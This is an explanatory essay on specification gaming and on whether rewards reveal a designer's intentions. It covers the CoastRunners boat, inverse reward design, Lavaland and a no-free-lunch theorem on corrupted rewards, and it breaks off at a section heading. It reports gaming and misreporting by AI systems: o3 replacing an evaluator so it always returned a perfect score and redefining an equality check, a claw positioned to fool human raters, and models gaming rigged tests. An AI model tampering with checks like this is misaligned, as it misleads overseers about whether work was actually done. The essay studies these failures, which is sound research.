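# Reward signals as evidence of a designer's intentions under specification gaming

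## Reward, intention and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning trains artificial systems by trial and error. A system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm then changes the system so that behaviour that earned high rewards becomes more likely. Designers choose the reward hoping for a particular result, such as a won game or a working program, but systems often earn it in some other way. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. It is a nuisance for engineers, and it also raises the question of how much anyone can infer about a designer's intentions from a reward that can be earned without the intended behaviour.

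OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, an agent (any system that chooses actions) trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play the game try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and trained the agent on it. The agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way on the track and did not finish the course, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

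Later accounts differ on an important detail, the origin of the points. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, presents them as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers give along the way to make a task easier to learn. According to OpenAI, nobody at the company wrote the points, and the researchers adopted the game's own score, which was made for human players.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which for the boat cover its position, the targets still standing and the other boats, and a set of actions, which here are the controls. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone, regardless of how the boat got there, which is what "Markov" means. A reward function maps each state to a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one with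 the largest expected sum of rewards over the length of the task. Staying in the lagoon can be optimal because three targets that keep coming back can add up to more than a long row of targets that the boat passes once, and the sum has no term for crossing the finish line. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the formalism defines optimal behaviour once there is a reward function but provides no information about where that function comes from, so somebody has to choose it.

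The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, and it appears in formulas as the true reward. A *reward function* is any rule, written or learned, that assigns a number to each situation or course of behaviour. The *proxy reward* is the reward function that the designer supplies in place of the intended objective, and the *reward signal* is the stream of numbers that the system receives. In CoastRunners, the intended objective was a quick finish and the proxy reward was the game's score. The signal matched the score exactly, so the gap was entirely between what OpenAI wanted and what the score measured.

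### Where the gap opens

The most familiar cause of the gap is choosing the wrong reward function, as OpenAI did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. Winning is so rare that a learning algorithm can't learn from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters indefinitely. The agents received the rewards that the scoring rule assigned, but the rule was a poor proxy for winning.

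In other cases the designer's rule is sound, but the signal is corrupted before it reaches the system. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that stands in the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and receives the maximum reward from then on. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran an experiment with the same structure. They put language models into small grid worlds that DeepMind researchers had built in 2017 to study safety problems. In one of them the agent should keep tomatoes watered, but one cell distorts its view so that every tomato looks watered. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in the hidden reward that tracks the real task. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, got 5.01 on both. The prompts left out the goal and the reward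 structure, so the figures are better evidence that the observed reward diverged from the hidden reward than that the model was pursuing the observed reward.

A system can also change the process that produces the number. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) collects cases from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software and research tasks. In one, instead of solving a programming problem, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always returned a perfect score. In another, it redefined the equality check so that any output counted as identical to the correct answer. Researchers call such interference reward tampering when the number is a reward. METR's test scores were not strictly rewards because, as METR notes, they never fed back into the model's training. METR reasonably infers that the model picked up the habit in training, where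 similar scores probably did feed back.

These cases overlap. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people compared pairs of video clips of a robot claw and picked the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. This is a corrupted signal because the people judged wrongly, but it is also close to tampering because the agent caused their error by where it placed the claw. Everitt and colleagues do not have to separate the cases mathematically, because one formula covers the boat, the shower and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. They write the observed reward in a state *s* as C*ₛ*(true reward in *s*), where C is a corruption function that may leave the reward unchanged or replace it with another value.

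But the cause matters a lot when a reward is used as evidence of a designer's intentions. A badly chosen reward function is still a person's choice, and a reader can ask why they made it. No designer chose the maximum reward in the shower, which comes from a short circuit, or o3's perfect score, which o3 produced itself.

### How common gaming is

Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the anecdotes were newly documented and told by the scientists themselves. Such a collection can show that specification gaming occurs in many kinds of system (games, robotics, image translation, code generation), but not how often it occurs, since people tell these stories because they are surprising.

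Measuring how often models game specifications requires a fixed set of tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one setting, a model must write a program that passes a list of tests, but one test expects a wrong answer, so passing every test means writing a wrong program. Every frontier model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings, Grok 4 the most and the two Claude models the least. The study also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Most of these models date from 2025, and the ranking is probably more out of date than the comparison within pairs.

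Rates of gaming also vary widely by task. METR found that an early version of o3 gamed 0.7 percent of its runs on one large suite of tasks but eventually gamed every run on one task from a second suite. One possible reason, according to METR, is that the model could see the entire scoring function on the second suite. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns that "reward hacking" covers several distinct mechanisms. It also declines to infer any general effect of model scale from comparisons of rates across models, which seems right.

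Some reported cases are doubtful as well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. In a small boat race, one of the DeepMind grid worlds, Çağatan and Zhao show GPT-5-mini stepping back and forth between two cells instead of following the circuit, and they call this reward hacking. But the model averaged only 9.43 in observed reward, while a Qwen model that completed laps averaged 24.07 and also did far better on the hidden measure. OpenAI's boat circled because circling earned a high reward, whereas GPT-5-mini's loop looks more like failure at the task.

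The other half of the definition, that the behaviour was unintended, can be applied only by an observer who already knows the intention. In all these cases the observer learned it from something other than the reward, either the researchers' statements of what they had wanted or a second, hidden score. A catalogue of gaming therefore includes only cases in which the reward was not the only evidence of the intention.

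### What it means for a reward to be evidence

Evidence here is a comparative notion. The philosopher Ian Hacking put forward the rule in 1965, and *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) sets it out under its usual name, the law of likelihood: an observation is better evidence for one hypothesis than for a rival if the observation is more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival. In this setting the observation is the reward and the hypotheses are intentions, so the quantity to look at is

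P(reward | intention A) / P(reward | intention B).

Statisticians call the two probabilities likelihoods. Hawthorne explains in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that likelihoods are distinct from the degree to which the evidence confirms the hypothesis. Here, a likelihood is how often a designer with that intention would come up with that reward.

In the boat example, to use invented numbers, a designer who wants the race finished might use the game's score as the reward 30 percent of the time, and a designer who just wants as many targets hit as possible might use it 90 percent of the time. The ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3 in favour of the targets, so on this account the score is evidence for the wrong intention. If two designers both want the race finished and only one minds damage to the boat, but neither has thought of a fire, each uses the score 30 percent of the time. The ratio is then 0.3/0.3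 = 1, so the score supports neither intention over the other and is no evidence of whether OpenAI minded a burning boat. The shower sensor returns the maximum whatever the designer wants, so the probability of that reading is 1 under every intention, and every ratio is also 1.

The score can favour the targets even though a racing game is plainly for racing, because evidence can support a hypothesis without making it the more probable one. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) takes up an objection that the statistician Richard Royall discussed in 1997. In it, someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. This would be certain if all 52 cards were aces of diamonds, but has a probability of 1/52 with a normal deck, so the card favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured some other trick deck just as strongly. Royall replied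 that the card is strong evidence, but not strong enough to overcome what one believed beforehand. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the earlier odds change. If the odds were 60 to 1 that someone who sets up a racing benchmark wants races finished, the ratio of 3 against reduces them to 20 to 1, and finishing races is still much the better guess.

The hypothesis that the designer wanted exactly what the reward function counts closely resembles the trick deck hypothesis. It will nearly always fit the reward best, so anyone who rejects it is relying on prior knowledge about people.

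The likelihoods are harder to establish, and they depend partly on the disputed detail about the boat. A designer who adopts a game's own score has decided much less about what to reward than one who writes a reward for green targets. According to Dharna and colleagues, adopting the score was the standard convention in research on games. If researchers use the score almost regardless of what they want, the likelihoods are similar, and their use of it is weak evidence for any particular intention.

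### Two questions and four views

The discussion so far has assumed a reader who is outside the training and can see the whole reward function. The agent in the lagoon never saw the scoring rule. It saw only the points it earned, and its own steering determined which points those were. Discussions of reward and intention often confuse what a reader can learn from a reward function someone has written with what a system can learn from a stream of rewards while it acts.

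Collecting more reward data reveals less about the designer's intention than one might expect. When a program computes the reward, the intention affects the signal only through the reward function, so a faithful signal can carry no more information about the intention than the function does. The ten-thousandth hit on a target confirms that targets score points but adds no evidence about whether OpenAI wanted them hit. Corruption makes this worse because, as Everitt and colleagues stress, the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one, and more data may not average out the error. By contrast, each human rating is a fresh judgment and may add information about what the rater wants, though the claw in front of the camera shows that these ratings can also mislead.

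There are four competing views of how reward relates to a designer's intentions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They call this inverse reward design. A more pessimistic view is that the signal alone is not enough to determine the intention. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a robot gets reward from a shower and from baking cakes, and cannot determine which reward is real and which is false. A third view is that the intention can no longer be inferred from the signal once the system can affect the signal it is supposed to learn from. The fourth view treats reward as a cause that strengthens some behaviours during training and weakens others, rather than as a message.

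## Reading a written reward as evidence of intent

People usually write reward functions with some care, and what people do is evidence of what they want. Researchers already infer goals from demonstrations of a task, an operator's control signals and answers to questions about which of two behaviours is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add written rewards to this list. In their view, a reward function is an observation about the intended objective, not its definition, so anyone who uses it needs a model of how designers' intentions affect the rewards they write.

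In their running example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to travel to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and writes a reward for arriving quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Then the robot comes across lava. The perception system has never processed lava, so its output is meaningless and the reward computed from it is arbitrary. If that reward happens to be high, a robot that maximises reward drives in. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on every map Alice tried, so her choice between the two rewards is no evidence of what she thinks about lava.

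Hadfield-Menell gave a more commercial version in an interview for a podcast on AI risk (Filan, 2021). A company that wants to sell household robots builds a warehouse full of mock homes, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot tidies them properly. The finished reward is good evidence that the engineers approve of what the robot does in the warehouse, but poor evidence of what they want it to do with anything the warehouse lacked.

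Reading a reward as evidence explains how it can be both informative and wrong. Alice's reward is wrong as a definition of what she wants, and a robot that treats it as a definition can only follow it. The same reward is still accurate as a report on lawns and dirt paths. This reading also makes the designer's job easier, because the incentives need to be right only for the situations the designer considered, not for every situation the robot might encounter.

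Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defends rewards against the objection that, if a reward is only an observation, a designer might do better to give some other kind of instruction. Its example is a robot arm with seven joints, whose motors nobody can work by hand. People instead give the arm a series of points to pass through, which amounts to a proxy reward that changes over time, and a controller works out the movements. More generally, a robot that infers its user's goals from direct orders will carry out an order only if some goal would make that action the best one. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, and the robot assumes that the user values some weighted sum of the two. No choice of weights makes the middle action strictly best, so the robot may ignore an order to take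 it. Behaviour that comes from optimising a proxy avoids this problem because it is the best behaviour for at least that proxy.

Filan objected in the interview that the text editor Emacs, which does exactly what he types, is much easier for him to predict than Google's search engine, which is designed to infer what he means. Predictability seems desirable in a system that could do a lot of damage. Hadfield-Menell answered that Emacs can do far fewer things, and that in complicated settings a predictable system is often predictably bad. That is a fair answer for the robot in the lava, but interpretation still makes prediction harder, since a designer who wants to foresee what an interpreting robot will do must know its assumptions about her as well as her own reward.

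### The parallel with speech

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proposal to the way people understand speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they all were. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. In an explanation that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners consider what else the speaker could have said, and reason that a speaker who meant all the apples would have said so.

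Recent models of this inference use two levels of Bayesian reasoning, as in this small invented example. Either all the apples are red or only some are, and the speaker can say "some" or "all". A literal listener knows only what the words mean. On hearing "some", which is true in both cases, this listener gives each case a probability of 1/2. On hearing "all", the listener is certain that all are red. Suppose the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability it leads the literal listener to give the true case. If only some apples are red, the speaker has to say "some". If all are red, "all" gives the true case a probability of 1 and "some" gives it 1/2, so the speaker says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. A second listener, who reasons about this speaker, hears "some" and compares how likely the speaker was to say it in each case, which is 1 if only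 some are red and 1/3 if all are. With even odds beforehand, the probability that only some are red is now 3/4.

In reward design, the literal listener is a robot that maximises the proxy exactly as written. The designer is the speaker and picks a reward with such a robot in mind. The second listener is whoever tries to recover the designer's intention, which may be a person or a better robot. As in the apple example, the alternatives matter. If Alice wanted no driving on grass at all, she could have written a reward that kept the robot off it. She wrote one that allows short cuts across the lawn, which is evidence that she tolerates some driving on grass.

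In the interview, Filan pointed out a limit to the parallel. A designer who knew that the robot would interpret her reward, and not just maximise it, might write a different one, and the robot would then have to interpret that. Human speakers and listeners adjust to each other in this way all the time, but inverse reward design stops after one round. Hadfield-Menell replied that the model is meant for designers who are not thinking very far ahead, and that a designer who did notice a gap would do better to add the missing situation to the training environment.

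### From reward design to its inverse

The formal version begins with the *reward design problem*, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009. It has four parts:

- the true reward, which only the designer knows
- a world model, meaning a Markov decision process without a reward, which describes where the designer expects the system to operate
- a set of proxy rewards from which the designer can choose
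- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory (a whole course of behaviour) for a given proxy and world model.

The designer has to find the proxy that leads to the behaviour with the highest true reward. *RDA* (2026) extends this formulation to designers who describe the intended behaviour in text or video.

Singh and his colleagues study limited agents. An agent that cannot plan far ahead may do better with a proxy that differs from the true reward, which is the point of shaping rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a limited designer instead, whose proxy differs from the true reward because she made a mistake. In inverse reward design, the observer lacks only the true reward. The observer has the proxy the designer chose, the world model, the agent model, the set of proxies and a set of candidate true rewards.

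To connect the proxy to the true reward, they assume that the better the behaviour a proxy leads to in the training environment, as judged by the *true* reward, the more likely a designer is to choose it. The inference depends on the reference to the training environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as an unknown random quantity, but it assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, so there is no reason to trust Alice's reward on grass more than on lava.

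The mathematics uses linear rewards. A list of numbers called features summarises each trajectory, for instance the steps spent on grass and the steps taken to the target. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so an intention is a list of weights *w*. Write φ(*p*) for the average features of the behaviour that a proxy *p* leads to in training. The true worth of that behaviour to a designer with weights *w* is then *w*·φ(*p*), each weight multiplied by its feature and the products added up. The observation model is

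P(*p* | *w*) = exp(β *w*·φ(*p*)) / Z(*w*).

β (beta) measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 she picks at random, so her choice is no evidence of her intentions. As β grows, she comes closer to always picking the best proxy available. The normalising constant Z(*w*) makes the probabilities of her possible choices add up to 1. It is the sum of exp(β *w*·φ(*q*)) over every proxy *q* she could have written, or an integral if the proxies form a continuous range.

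Bayes' rule turns this around. The posterior probability of an intention *w* is proportional to its prior probability, P(*w*), times the probability that a designer with that intention would have chosen the proxy:

P(*w* | *p*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ(*p*)) / Z(*w*).

### A boat with two courses

A simplified version of the boat race can be worked by hand. In training, the boat can either finish, which brings 1 win and 1 point, or idle, which brings neither. The designer chooses between two proxies, one that leads the boat to finish and one that leads it to idle. The four candidate intentions are weights on wins and points, each with a prior probability of 1/4. A designer with weights (1, 0) cares only about winning, one with (0, 1) cares only about points, one with (0.5, 0.5) cares about both equally, and one with (−1, 0) wants the boat to lose.

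Idling is worth 0 under all four intentions. Finishing is worth 1 under the first three and −1 under the last, which is the intention to lose. With β = 2, a designer who values finishing at 1 chooses the finishing proxy with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a designer who wants to lose chooses it with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + 1), or about 0.12. If the designer chooses the finishing proxy, each of the first three intentions has a posterior probability of 0.88/(3 × 0.88 + 0.12), or about 0.32.

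| Weights on (win, points) | True worth of finishing | Probability of choosing the finishing proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The reward is evidence against the wish to lose, by a factor of about 7.4. Had the designer chosen the idling proxy, the posterior for that wish would have been 0.71. But the reward doesn't distinguish winning from points, because the two always come together on the training course. More faith in the designer doesn't help distinguish them. At β = 5, the posterior for the wish to lose falls to 0.002, and the other three rise to 0.333 each and can go no higher than a third.

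The calculation does not depend on what the finishing proxy rewards. Even if it rewarded points, as in CoastRunners, the intention to win would be exactly as probable as the intention to score. Inverse reward design removes the usual advantage of a literal reading because it assumes that designers care only about the behaviour a reward leads to. Words, by contrast, have a meaning before anybody works out why the speaker chose them. If Alice could choose between a counter for wins and a counter for points and picked points, most people would take this as some evidence that she cared about points, but under the model it would not be evidence. The model is probably closer to the truth for CoastRunners, because OpenAI used the score that the game already had.

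The real boat also shows how much the inference depends on the description of the training environment. OpenAI's agent trained on the course that contained the lagoon. Suppose circling, worth 0 wins and 3 points, replaces idling as the second option, and the designer picks a proxy that leads to circling over one that leads to finishing. With the same four candidates and β = 2, the posterior for the intention to win drops to 0.04, the same as the wish to lose had before, and the intention to score points leads with 0.36. This result is misleading because the designer overlooked circling, while the calculation treats the choice of proxy as approval of it.

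It avoids this error only if the training environment is the course that OpenAI's researchers had in mind, where boats that hit targets also finish. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell allowed for two readings of "training environment". It can be the set of situations in which the designer tested the system and improved the reward until the behaviour was good, in which case there is a record of it. Or it can be the designer's mental picture of where the system will operate, which an observer also has to infer. He compared the second case to following a colleague's instructions, which is hard to do well without some idea of the circumstances the colleague is imagining. Specification gaming like that in CoastRunners falls mostly under the second reading, where the inference needs information about the designer that the reward does not contain.

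### The normalising constant

Z(*w*) takes most of the computing effort, and it has also confused readers. NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its referees' reports. One referee suspected that the core idea was confused, because the denominator in Bayes' rule sums over the hypotheses, here the possible true rewards, whereas the constant in the submitted paper summed over the possible proxies. The referee raised the score after the authors clarified the section. There are two constants. One makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every candidate true reward, so an observer can leave it until the end. The other, Z(*w*), makes the probabilities of the designer's choices add up to 1 and differs between candidates.

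Leaving out Z would distort the inference. For example, the boat could have a third feature, being on the water, which is 1 whether it finishes or idles. A designer who puts a weight of 1 on winning has the same reason to prefer finishing as one who puts 1 on winning and 5 on being on the water. Without Z, the second designer would score exp(2 × 6) and the first exp(2 × 1), so the second would look about 22,000 times as probable, only because being on the water adds 5 to the value of every outcome. Z is larger for the second designer by the same factor, so after the division both have a probability of 0.88 of choosing the finishing proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that adding a constant to the features of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. Z also brings the alternatives from the apple example into the formula, since it measures how well the designer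 could have done by writing something else.

To compute the likelihood's normalising constant, an observer must solve a planning problem for every possible proxy to find the behaviour it would lead to. If the weights are continuous, there are infinitely many proxies. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) explain in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that the constant for the posterior, by contrast, requires no further planning.

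Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways round the problem. One is to draw a finite sample of proxies, find the behaviour that each leads to, and sum over the sample. They found that it helped to add the behaviour that is best for the candidate intention itself. Hadfield-Menell suggests a reason in his thesis, which is that the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often a reasonable approximation to the whole. (The thesis also restores an exponential that is missing from this term in the 2017 paper.)

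The second way replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β. This turns the problem into *inverse reinforcement learning*, the older technique of inferring a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in training if it maximised the proxy, then infers what reward an expert was pursuing as if it had watched the expert behave that way β times. The better the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards, the higher β is and the more demonstrations the robot counts.

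In the boat example, β = 2 means two pretended demonstrations of finishing. An expert who values finishing at 1 and idling at 0 would finish with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and one who values finishing at −1 would finish with probability 0.27. The probabilities of two demonstrations are then 0.53 and 0.07, which give the same posteriors as before, 0.32 and 0.04. The approximation matches the full model here because the candidates value finishing at exactly 1 or −1. If we added a fifth candidate who didn't care whether the boat finished, the full model would favour a designer who wants to finish over the indifferent one by 1.8 to 1, and the approximation would do so by 2.1 to 1.

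The approximation works because, on this view, a proxy conveys only which behaviour is good in training. Mindermann and colleagues show how little information that can be. In their example, Alice is writing a reward for a program that buys plane tickets. She likes low prices, but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid a night flight. At first she penalises only the price, and the program picks a 6-dollar flight when she would have preferred a non-stop flight for 7 dollars. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the 7-dollar flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about night flights because the program never wrongly chose one. An observer can conclude only that the 7-dollar flight was the best on offer. Mindermann and colleagues point out that even someone who knew Alice disliked stops would have trouble guessing whether she would take a cheap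 night flight over a more expensive day flight. They propose asking her further questions to find out.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the inference in Lavaland, a grid world based on Alice's problem. The robot moves one cell at a time in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells, and the true objective is to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. One robot maximised the proxy literally. The others computed a posterior over true rewards, using either the sampled constant or the pretended demonstrations, and then planned cautiously by judging routes under the least favourable rewards in a sample from the posterior. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

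There were four conditions. The first two made things easy by giving the robot a ready-made indicator for each type of terrain.

In the side-effects case, the robot has an indicator for lava, but training contains no lava, so any weight on the indicator produces the same training behaviour. A robot that takes the proxy reward literally uses whatever weight the proxy happens to contain.

In the reward hacking case, the robot has two sensors, which agree about dirt, grass and targets throughout training but disagree about lava in the test. In the version in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the first sensor reads lava as a target, the second reads it as grass, and the proxy uses only the first. A robot that takes the proxy literally heads for the lava if it is closer than the real target. As with wins and points in the boat example, two quantities that go together in training later diverge, and the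 reward includes only one of them.

The other two conditions replaced the indicators with 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a probability distribution that depended on the terrain. The robot was not told that lava existed. The designer had in mind a reward of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

In the raw-observations case, the researchers used 1,000 sample cells of the three known types to fit a linear function from the 50 numbers to the reward.

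*Classifier features.* They trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels.

The robots that used the posterior entered lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, so one method dealt with two different faults in a reward. The result was similar for raw observations, which is more impressive because neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. Lava cells produced unusual numbers, and many reward functions that agreed with the proxy on dirt, grass and targets would have penalised those numbers heavily. The paper gives the rates only in a bar chart, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to state.

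Every method did worse with classifier features. A classifier with only three terrain labels must assign one of them to lava, and on a map with several lava cells it has a fair chance of labelling at least one as a target, which directly misleads the literal robot. Classifier features also make the inference harder, because the training behaviour that the robot has to explain comes from planning over the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The robot must therefore find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is. With raw observations the proxy is already linear, so the first task is much easier.

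The experiments are good evidence that the method can prevent one kind of accident in a small world, but weaker evidence that it recovers intentions. The researchers measured only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. No human designer took part, either. In the two easy conditions the researchers chose the proxy at random, whereas the inference assumes that somebody chose it because it worked well in training. In a report published by NIPS, one referee liked the formulation and recommended acceptance, but called the test problems toys and asked for a real one with a reward obtained from a person.

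The inference also doesn't establish that lava is bad. No behaviour in training touches lava, so the weight on lava cancels out of the observation model, and its posterior is the same as its prior if the prior treats the weights as independent. As Hadfield-Menell told Filan, from the robot's standpoint the unknown terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. The robot avoids lava because it plans cautiously where the posterior is uncertain.

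### What the inference takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits, including the restriction to linear rewards, which is still a common simplification. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers use it to keep reward inference tractable and easy to explain. The features determine what a weighted sum can express. The 2017 paper gives the example of a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue light. Lava is red, grass is green and targets are yellow, which is red plus green. Negative weights on red and green keep the robot away from lava and grass, but they also give the targets a negative reward. Without further features, no choice of weights expresses what Alice wants.

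The second limit is that the prior must give some probability to the true reward or something close to it, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the candidates it starts with. In the boat example, every candidate is a combination of wins and points, so no written reward could lead the observer to conclude that the designer minds fires. Mindermann and colleagues show what happens when the prior leaves out the truth. They simulated a designer whose true reward included interactions between features, and ran one version of the inference that wrongly assumed a linear reward. Although its posterior narrowed to a few candidates, the system did badly in new environments. A version that allowed for interactions did well, even though the simulated designer still answered only questions about linear rewards. Better methods can therefore drop the assumption of linearity, at least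 in small problems, but they still need the true reward or something close to it among the candidates.

Nobody has a general method for choosing the prior. A NIPS referee asked where it should come from and conceded that there could be no universal answer. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the team had used a Gaussian prior (a bell curve) out of laziness, and that a better one would allow for rare but catastrophic outcomes. The written reward provides no evidence about lava, so conclusions about lava depend entirely on the prior.

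Someone also has to choose the value of β. Mindermann and colleagues warn that it may need tuning for each application, since too low a value wastes evidence and too high a value leads the system to infer too much from the designer's choices. In their experiments, they set β to 0.5 for both the simulated designer and the system that interpreted her, so the system knew exactly how reliable she was, which nobody knows about a real designer. The meaning of β also depends on the scale of the weights. A designer with weights (2, 0) and β = 2 behaves just like one with weights (1, 0) and β = 4, so it is hard to tell a designer who cares a great deal from one who is merely good at writing rewards.

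The observation model leaves out some evidence because it treats the training environment as given and unrelated to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that designers tend to choose their test situations to convey what they think is important. If the household robot company fills its warehouse with fragile vases, this suggests that its engineers care about breakages, whatever reward they end up writing.

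The last limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is their simple account of error. They treat a designer's mistakes as independent and random, and as more likely when they do little harm in training. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) similarly assumes that when a designer writes several proxies, each depends only on the true reward and its own training environment. Real mistakes may well be systematic. An engineer who forgets lava on one map will probably forget it on the next, and researchers who use a game's score out of convention will do so in game after game. A robot that treats these choices as independent evidence will become increasingly certain of something nobody intended.

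## Why the signal alone cannot fix the intention

Inverse reward design can infer a designer's intention from a written reward only because it assumes something about the mistakes designers make. Everitt and colleagues proved that, without any such assumption, a system learning from its reward has no guarantee of doing better than chance at what the designer wants. They also found that some plausible assumptions are not enough to restore the inference.

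### The corrupt reward model

The model is a Markov decision process with the corruption function C added. In each state *s*, C turns the true reward R(*s*), a number between 0 and 1, into the observed reward C*ₛ*(R(*s*)). This mapping can differ between states.

The system observes its current state and the reward signal there, but not the true reward R or the corruption C. Its only other information is the class of environments it might be in, each a combination of transition rule, true reward and corruption.

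Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy collects over *t* steps than the best policy for that environment. Because the system could be in any environment in the class, they use worst-case regret, the largest regret the policy could have in any of them. If worst-case regret is low, the policy will do nearly as well as the best policy, whatever the designer wants.

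### Every intention has a reverse

If the class contains every possible true reward and every possible corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

To prove it, take any environment, with true reward R and corruption C. Build a second environment with the same states and actions, but reverse every true reward, so that R⁻(*s*) = 1 − R(*s*). Give it a corruption function that reverses its input before doing what C did, so that C⁻*ₛ*(*x*) = C*ₛ*(1 − *x*). The two reversals cancel:

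C⁻*ₛ*(R⁻(*s*)) = C*ₛ*(1 − (1 − R(*s*))) = C*ₛ*(R(*s*)).

The observed reward is therefore the same in every state of both environments. A policy can respond only to what the system observes, so it behaves the same way in both. Each step that brings a true reward of R(*s*) in the first environment brings 1 − R(*s*) in the second, so a policy that collects a total of G over *t* steps in the first collects *t* − G in the second.

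Let M be the most true reward that any policy could collect in the first environment, and *m* the least. The policy's regret there is M − G. In the second environment, the best policy is the one that was worst in the first. It collects *t* − *m*, so the regret is

(*t* − *m*) − (*t* − G) = G − *m*.

The two regrets add up to M − *m*, so at least one of them is (M − *m*)/2 or more. M − *m* is the regret of the worst possible policy in the first environment. To complete the proof, we choose the first environment to be the one where this difference is largest.

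In the smallest case, with two rooms, a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either the designer wants the robot in the shower and the signal is accurate, or the designer wants it in the kitchen and the signal is inverted.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if the signal is faithful | True reward if the signal is inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
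| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy that spends a share *p* of its time in the shower has a regret per step of 1 − *p* on the first reading and *p* on the second. The larger of the two is at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if the robot divides its time evenly. More steps would not help, because both readings predict exactly the same observations. Every observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and, by the law of likelihood, favors neither reading.

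Everitt and colleagues find the theorem unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. In practice, inverted rewards are very rare, so an observer who thinks inversion very unlikely will nearly always be right. That confidence comes from knowing about designers and sensors, and seeing the signal adds nothing to it.

The theorem applies directly to a written reward. Someone who reads the whole scoring rule of CoastRunners knows the observed reward in every state, but the reversal works as well on a complete list of observed rewards as on a stream of them. The observation model in inverse reward design supplies the missing connection between the written reward and the designer's intention.

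### Limited corruption is not enough

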